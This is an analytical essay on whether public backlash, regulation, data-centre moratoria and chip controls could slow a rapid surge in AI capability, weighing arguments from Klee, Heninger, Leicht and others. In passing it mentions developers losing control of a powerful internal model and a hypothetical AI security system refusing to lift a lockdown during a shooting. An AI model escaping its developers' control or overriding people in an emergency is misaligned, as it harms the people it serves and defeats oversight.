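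No one knows how long opponents have before a surge in AI progress. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project gave a median date of the end of 2028 for the full automation of AI research, while METR's simpler model gives about 2032. Kokotajlo also expects social change to lag behind the technology because people will still think at normal speed, although AI assistants may help them keep up somewhat. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* concludes that guardrails must be in place before such a surge begins.

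Early organizing has drawbacks. The industry gets the same years to build its own lobby and win over users, and it has already started with the AI super PACs. Lawmakers who act early also have to guess what they are regulating. Europe's 2001 law on GM crops ended up covering gene editing, and a law aimed at today's chatbots could just as easily miss whatever drives a surge.

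## Whether backlash could slow a rapid rise in AI capability

In 2022 the charitable FTX Future Fund offered prizes for essays that might change its estimate of when someone would build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly any mental task a person can. The fund put the chance of AGI by 2043 at 20 percent. Trevor Klee argued in his entry that the fund had considered only technical obstacles and should lower its figure to 2 percent, because the public would intervene before anyone built AGI.

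### Accidents, stigma and ordinary regulation

Klee expected an AI system well short of AGI to cause a frightening, heavily publicized mishap. In one of his examples, a school's automated security system won't lift a lockdown during a shooting, trapping students inside, and their parents win a rule requiring human overrides on all AI. In another, a drug cartel uses AI to design new forms of methamphetamine, and the federal drug agency claims authority over AI models. Each rule would add cost and paperwork without ending AI development, until a new model became as hard to bring to market as a new drug. Klee thought this would delay AGI by at least a few decades.

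Klee relies heavily on Three Mile Island, which he calls a decisive turning point for nuclear power. This is the weakest part of his argument, because American utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors four years before the accident. An accident probably does the most damage to an industry already in commercial trouble, but AI is growing fast. According to Data Center Frontier's *AI Infrastructure’s Next Bottleneck May Be Public Acceptance*, forecasters expected leading firms to spend roughly $710 billion on North American data centers by 2026. Serious AI incidents since Klee wrote have also led only to narrow rules. He could answer that none was bad enough, but he never says how bad an accident would have to be, which makes his prediction hard to test.

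Moral stigma could in principle work faster than regulation. If enough people came to see AI research as evil, researchers might leave for cybersecurity or computer games to avoid the disapproval of friends and relatives. Investors might avoid AI companies, as some already avoid tobacco and weapons makers, and banks, law firms and landlords might refuse to serve them. Politicians would then find it easier to pass laws against AI research, as they did against human cloning. Stigma could also spread between countries without a treaty.

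However, people seldom shun something they use themselves, and most American adults have tried a major AI tool. Stigma might also drive away the researchers most worried about AI's dangers, since those who see less danger have less reason to leave. Jacob Coxon, for example, resigned from Anthropic because of the danger. A company also needs fewer willing researchers as its AI systems do more of the research.

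In *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* (AI Impacts, 2023), Jeffrey Heninger argues against the view that only a worldwide police state could stop AI for long. He gives the example of nuclear power in the United States. A regulator tightened its rules, and the country built no new nuclear plants from 1978 until 2023, while the rest of the economy kept growing. He suggests that someone told in 1978 about this long gap in construction might have predicted a nuclear war or economic collapse.

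Heninger's main claim is that most new work in an industry comes from clusters in one or a few cities. These clusters are hard to build, and if regulation destroys one, it typically does not reappear in another country. He also points out that copying a finished technology is much easier than inventing it, so a ban works best before the invention exists. He admits that AI differs from most technologies, since researchers can work remotely and anyone who obtains a finished system can copy it like other software. But he thinks governments could control AI through its chips, because only a few companies can make the best ones.

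The claim about clusters fits AI badly. China already has its own AI industry, and its best models are only months behind American ones, so if work stopped in California, it would not have to restart from nothing elsewhere. Heninger's historical cases are also mostly evidence that a pause can last about 50 years, and much weaker evidence of whether anyone can impose one during a two-year surge.

All these arguments hold only if people notice the surge in time and turn against it, opponents have some power over the companies' research, and the work does not move elsewhere.

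### Would anyone notice in time?

A rapid rise in AI capability could begin inside a few companies without the public seeing any change. A company could spend months using its best model to design the next one while selling customers an older model. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) considers this combination of fast progress and slow release, and notes that outsiders would know little about the new abilities until the company deployed them.

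Even visible progress may not alarm people. Pew's measure of concern about AI has barely moved since 2023. People seem to react more to a lost job or a building site than to a better test score.

On the other hand, a surge may come with some warning. Forecasters who expect gradual progress argue that AI will speed up AI research slightly, then modestly, then dramatically. Companies also talk openly about what they are doing. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, one of the companies trying to automate AI research, wrote in *Automating AI Research* (2026) that he had reluctantly concluded that AI systems would soon carry out this research from end to end.

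People could also react before a surge begins. Jedlička compares this to a bank run, in which customers who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and so cause the failure. If many voters came to expect superintelligence soon, their reaction could change AI policy even if they were wrong about the date. He calls this a "social singularity". The idea is reasonable, but the warnings of September 2026 hardly changed the polls.

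Specialists would probably notice a surge in AI capability well before most voters did. Governments might not notice much sooner than voters. The Australian government learned of the breach of its Medicare portal three months after it happened, and a delay that long would take up a quarter of a one-year surge.

### Anger and dependence

Even people who notice a surge may welcome it. *The Closing Window* (2026), which examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, warns that the most visible drawbacks of restraint will grow as the economy, the armed forces and daily life come to depend on AI. New medicines or well-loved AI companions could also increase public support for AI. Jedlička imagines a resistance movement of people who have lost work or independence, which opposes an "AI-loyalist" bloc of workers and firms whose incomes depend on the industry's growth. He adds that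 many of those who lose out would be skilled professionals, who may organize more easily than earlier victims of automation did.

Anton Leicht argued in *The AI Takeoff Political Economy* (2025) that political support for building AGI was weaker than it looked. Technology executives had tied themselves to the Republicans, which gave Democrats a reason to undo the industry's gains once they returned to power. An accident could also end support quickly. Workers can block automation even when the gains to everyone else are large, as American dockworkers had recently done. Leicht expects AI to threaten many more groups like the dockworkers, including richer ones.

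Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, went further in ChinaTalk's August 2026 interview *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis*, saying that even a small rise in unemployment could make AI a major political issue. One percentage point of American unemployment is about 1.7 million people, and companies already blame AI for layoffs that have other causes. He thought job losses among new graduates would be especially explosive because so many families hope their children will have office careers. He expected politicians to wait for the midterm results and then feel forced to act in 2027.

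His 2025 warning depended on Democrats winning control of Congress. They did so in the midterms, but mostly for reasons other than AI, and the new Congress has yet to meet. Spotlight PA (2026) reported that opposition to data centers is strong in both parties, so it may survive changes of government better than most causes do.

Dependence on AI and opposition to it can also grow together. A bookkeeper may rely on a chatbot every day and still fear what the next version will do to her job. *The Closing Window* suggests that governments restrain the development of new systems but let people keep using existing ones. This policy would avoid a user revolt like Uber's, because nobody would lose a service they have. But it would do nothing for a bookkeeper whom an existing system has replaced, so it might lose the support of the angriest voters.

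### Rules on use are easier to win than rules on research

The split between displaced workers and people worried about losing control of AI matters because the two groups want different things. Leicht told ChinaTalk that 10 percent unemployment would certainly lead to a pause on deploying AI, but probably not on developing it. Displaced workers would mainly object that AI was suddenly everywhere, and a ban on AI accountants would meet their demand. An AI company could then use the chips freed by the ban to improve its models in private. People worried about losing control of AI would not consider this a pause.

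Restrictions on the use of AI could still slow research by reducing its funding. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* points out that companies justify their enormous spending partly by expecting customers to adopt the results. Suppose a company spends $40 billion a year, of which $30 billion comes from customers and $10 billion from investors. If a new law halves its sales, it needs $25 billion from investors instead of $10 billion to maintain its spending. Investors may refuse, especially if they expect the law to last. But a company that has already raised enough money for two years could finish a two-year surge in capability before the money ran out.

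Opponents could also try to limit the data centers, chips and money that AI research needs. Axios' *Local opposition creates roadblocks for AI boom* (2026) called local opposition the one thing that could slow the AI boom. A town council can refuse a new data center, but it has little power over those already running. National governments control chip exports and could license training, though they have the strongest reasons to want powerful AI. Investors could withdraw their money at any time, but so far they have mostly wanted to invest more.

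Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a stronger measure, the AI Data Center Moratorium Act, in March 2026. It would stop new construction nationwide until Congress passed protections for workers, consumers and the environment. In May, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) said that most observers did not expect the bill to advance in either chamber. That was before the Democrats' victory, but President Trump could still veto the bill.

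Leicht doubts that any government would order an indefinite halt to AI development, because a halt would crash the stock market. People whose pensions depend on share prices therefore have a stake in AI, even if they have never used a chatbot. He considers a modest, coordinated slowdown more realistic, in which companies move some of their computing power from training new models to running existing ones.

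### More chips or better software

How much a construction ban could slow a surge in AI capability depends on what drives the surge. If AI improves mainly because companies keep adding chips, limits on chips, power or buildings will slow it directly, though a ban on new buildings may take years to have an effect. If the surge comes from AI systems finding better ways to train AI, companies apply those methods to chips they already own, which a ban on new data centers doesn't take away.

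Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out when better software could keep progress accelerating without more chips or people. They measure the efficiency of algorithms by how little computing power it takes to train a model to a given level. Suppose this efficiency rises by 1 percent. Apart from any help from AI, the amount of further improvement that researchers find each month then changes by s percent. The higher efficiency also raises the models' capability by c percent, and each 1 percent of capability increases what researchers find by r percent. In this simplified notation, progress accelerates by itself if

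s + rc > 1

With invented values of s = 0.4, c = 0.5 and r = 0.8, the total is 0.8. Each gain then leads to a proportionally smaller one, and growth slows. If AI becomes more useful to researchers and r rises to 1.4, the total is 1.1, and growth keeps speeding up until some other limit stops it.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They roughly estimate that the actual gain per point since coding agents arrived is 9 percent, though it has been rising. Claude Fable 5.2 beat the previous record by five points, which would make research about 54 percent more productive at 9 percent per point, or about twice as productive at 15 percent. The 9 percent estimate suggests that a self-sustaining surge had not begun by September 2026, but it is too uncertain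 to rule out one starting soon.

Experts disagree about whether a rapid rise in AI capability is coming. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* accepts that AI is improving AI but does not expect a sudden takeoff, and Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* suggests that a lack of suitable training data could slow progress. Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. If an AI system produces ten times as many ideas but the company can test only as many as before, most of the extra ideas are useless. A limit on hardware would therefore slow even a surge driven by software.

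If experiments are not such a tight limit, freezing the number of chips would achieve much less. Cunningham and colleagues report that the training time needed to match GPT-2, a small model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 times a year. At that rate, two years of better algorithms would make existing chips as useful as 6.5 times as many. The gain during a freeze would probably be smaller, because past improvements in algorithms depended partly on a growing supply of chips. Heninger also expects research on algorithms to slow during a long pause as money and talent move to other industries.

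To slow a software-driven surge reliably, a government would have to limit what companies do with AI inside their own laboratories, perhaps by licensing automated research or capping the computing power it uses. It would also need inspectors who could recognize a violation. No restriction that AI's opponents had won by late 2026 limits this internal work. Backlash therefore has a much better chance of slowing a surge that depends on new hardware.

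### Would the work move elsewhere?

Restricting AI in one place may only move the work elsewhere, and computing moves more easily than most industries. A data center in Australia can train a model for a company in San Francisco.

A data center project that meets local resistance in the United States may not have to move far to escape it. AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* describes a project that met resistance in Memphis and moved across the state line, where it affected the same people's air and water. The institute, which studies the social effects of AI, therefore wants a time-limited national moratorium. Even a state with many sites to offer can tighten its rules, as Texas did when it paused new grid connections, but developers would find a national moratorium much harder to avoid.

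Companies could also build abroad. Leicht told ChinaTalk that Australia could add a few gigawatts quickly, and that building in allied countries would spread the costs and the political trouble. But a host government could threaten to shut off the chips during a dispute, and some sites would be vulnerable to drone attacks. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Big Tech’s Data Center Assumptions Are Unraveling* (2026) argued that events in Maine and the United Arab Emirates that spring had undermined the companies' assumptions about where they could build. The United States hosts 54 percent of the world's largest data centers, according to the Washington Examiner, so moving abroad at the necessary scale would be difficult. Foreign sites would probably offset part of the effect of an American ban, after a delay.

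China is the more serious problem. Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best downloadable Chinese model, was about three months behind the best publicly available American models in early December. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) found a longer gap in cybersecurity. Both compare released models, so the gap with the models American companies use internally is probably larger.

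If American companies stopped all progress for a year while Chinese companies, starting three months behind, kept their current pace, the Chinese models would catch up after three months and be nine months ahead by the end. The best AI in the world would be only three months behind where it would have been without the pause, and Chinese companies would own it.

But Chinese companies probably could not keep that pace alone. They don't have enough advanced chips of their own and have rented American ones in overseas data centers. A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, requires licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026)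 cites unnamed sources who said Moonshot, which makes Kimi, expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost this access completely.

If that meant AI progressed at half speed across China, catching up would take six months instead of three, and the year-long American pause would set the world's best AI back nine months. The calculation is crude, because a company can release models less often but improve each one more. Chinese models also benefit from imitating American ones, so an American pause could slow them further. The chip rule was a response to competition with China, not public anger, but it could make a pause won by public anger more effective.

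Leicht warns that a pause of several years would give China time to build its own advanced chip industry, and the United States would then lose its main advantage. He thinks an agreement to prevent this would require inspecting much of Chinese industrial policy, which China is very unlikely to allow.

China's government restricts what chatbots can tell the public, but it also spends heavily on AI research, partly for military purposes. Klee thought China would clamp down on AI too, because its government crushes anything that might threaten its control, but the government can keep a powerful system from its citizens and still want one for itself. Acemoglu and Robinson's theory also suggests that rulers are less willing to block a technology when they face a strong foreign rival, and the United States and China are each other's strongest rivals in AI.

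The same rivalry weakens support for a pause in the United States. Salo (2026) argues for continued building in *Backlash against data centers could cost the US its AI edge*, and the argument also appeals to some Democrats. Senator John Fetterman opposed a moratorium, saying "I refuse to help hand the lead in AI to China." *From AGI to ASI* (2026) treats backlash as a plausible influence on when AI might surpass human ability, but notes that economic and military competition discourage slowing down unilaterally.

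### Does it matter if only adoption slows?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think society can worry less about the speed of research. In AI as Normal Technology they argue that AI's benefits and harms come from its deployment, which is slow. Companies have to build usable products, workers have to learn to use them, and organizations and laws have to change. American air traffic control still uses technology from the middle of the twentieth century, even though its drawbacks are well known. AI cannot remove such obstacles by improving its own design, so even recursive self-improvement (AI that repeatedly improves AI) would not transform society overnight.

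If this is right, backlash can do a lot of good even if it doesn't slow the rise in AI capability. For example, a licensing board that keeps AI out of hospitals until someone tests it properly slows the effects of that rise.

In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project disagrees because it expects the most aggressive users to set the pace. Hospitals may take years to approve an AI diagnostic tool, but one study found that 76 percent of doctors had already used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their hospital's approval. More importantly, the group thinks the outcome depends on three early adopters: AI companies, the government and the military. AI companies face little regulation, know how to use AI, and have a strong incentive to use their best models for research. If this research produced superintelligence, the companies could use it to help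 overcome obstacles outside the industry.

The 76 percent figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because it counts a doctor who asks ChatGPT one question the same as one who relies on it all day. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an August 2024 study in which 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but for no more than 3.5 percent of working hours. They may well be right about how quickly AI will change hospitals or courts.

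But slow adoption by hospitals does not slow research inside an AI company, so the AI Futures Project has the stronger argument about how fast capability could rise. Leicht points out that while a company is still using a powerful model only internally, thieves could steal it or its developers could lose control of it. Delaying adoption by customers would not prevent either.

Public reaction to a rapid rise in AI capability may be harder to predict than the rise itself. Narayanan and Kapoor caution both sides about prediction, noting that Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project forecast in 2021 what AI would be like by 2026, and was remarkably accurate about the technology but mostly wrong about its effects on society.

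### How backlash could backfire

Restrictions can make AI development more secretive without slowing it. If governments strictly regulate only the models that companies sell, companies have a reason to keep their best models private. Outside researchers and ordinary users would then have fewer chances to discover faults, and the public would learn less about how fast AI was improving, which would make it harder for opponents of AI to campaign again.

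Public alarm could also put AI development under military control. Klee expected this to slow development to the pace of a fighter jet program, because civilians would find it hard to work on a military technology. But governments can move fast when they fear a rival. The Manhattan Project, the secret American program to build the atomic bomb, took about three years. Military control would also remove many of the chances opponents have had to block projects, because secret projects don't go before town councils for hearings. The US Defense Department already works with AI companies, and signed $800 million in contracts with four of them in 2025.

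Frightened officials can also write rules for the wrong danger. The Trump administration had promised to leave AI companies alone, but in 2026 it intervened dramatically after Anthropic's Claude Mythos showed how well AI could find security holes in software. Leicht thinks the government overreacted because it had long ignored the subject and built up little expertise. In his view, the resulting system focuses far too much on hacking. Giving defenders early access to a model makes sense if they can use it to repair their software. Early access helps much less against a model that can design a new disease, because nobody can stockpile vaccines for every possible germ.

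Local opponents also sometimes worry about harms that a project is unlikely to cause. *The Political Backlash to Data Centers* (Rinehart, 2026) describes an online argument about a proposed data center in Springfield, Illinois. Commenters were preoccupied with its water use, although its cooling system would recirculate the same water, and feared higher electricity bills, although the company had agreed to pay the full cost of its service. Such complaints are sometimes justified. Truth on the Market's *The Data Center Chessboard Has No Pause Button* (2026) cites an estimate that growth in peak demand, mostly from data centers, caused about half of a recent rise in what the largest US grid operator pays to keep power plants available, though a moratorium would not address the other half.

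A construction ban is also a blunt way to control AI. The Cato Institute, which generally opposes regulation, warns that a ban would hold back cloud computing along with AI, and Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* mainly objects that a ban does not replace oversight. A ban does not restrict what a company may do with the chips it already has. A company with plenty of chips could keep training models, while a new competitor or a university would have nowhere to install them.

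Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* (2026) argues from the left that moratoria are likely to worsen the concentration of wealth that their supporters want to stop. If a ban kept new data centers from opening while demand kept growing, for example, the owners of existing ones could charge more. The largest AI companies own or lease many of those data centers, so some of the firms that protesters most dislike might end up richer and with fewer rivals.
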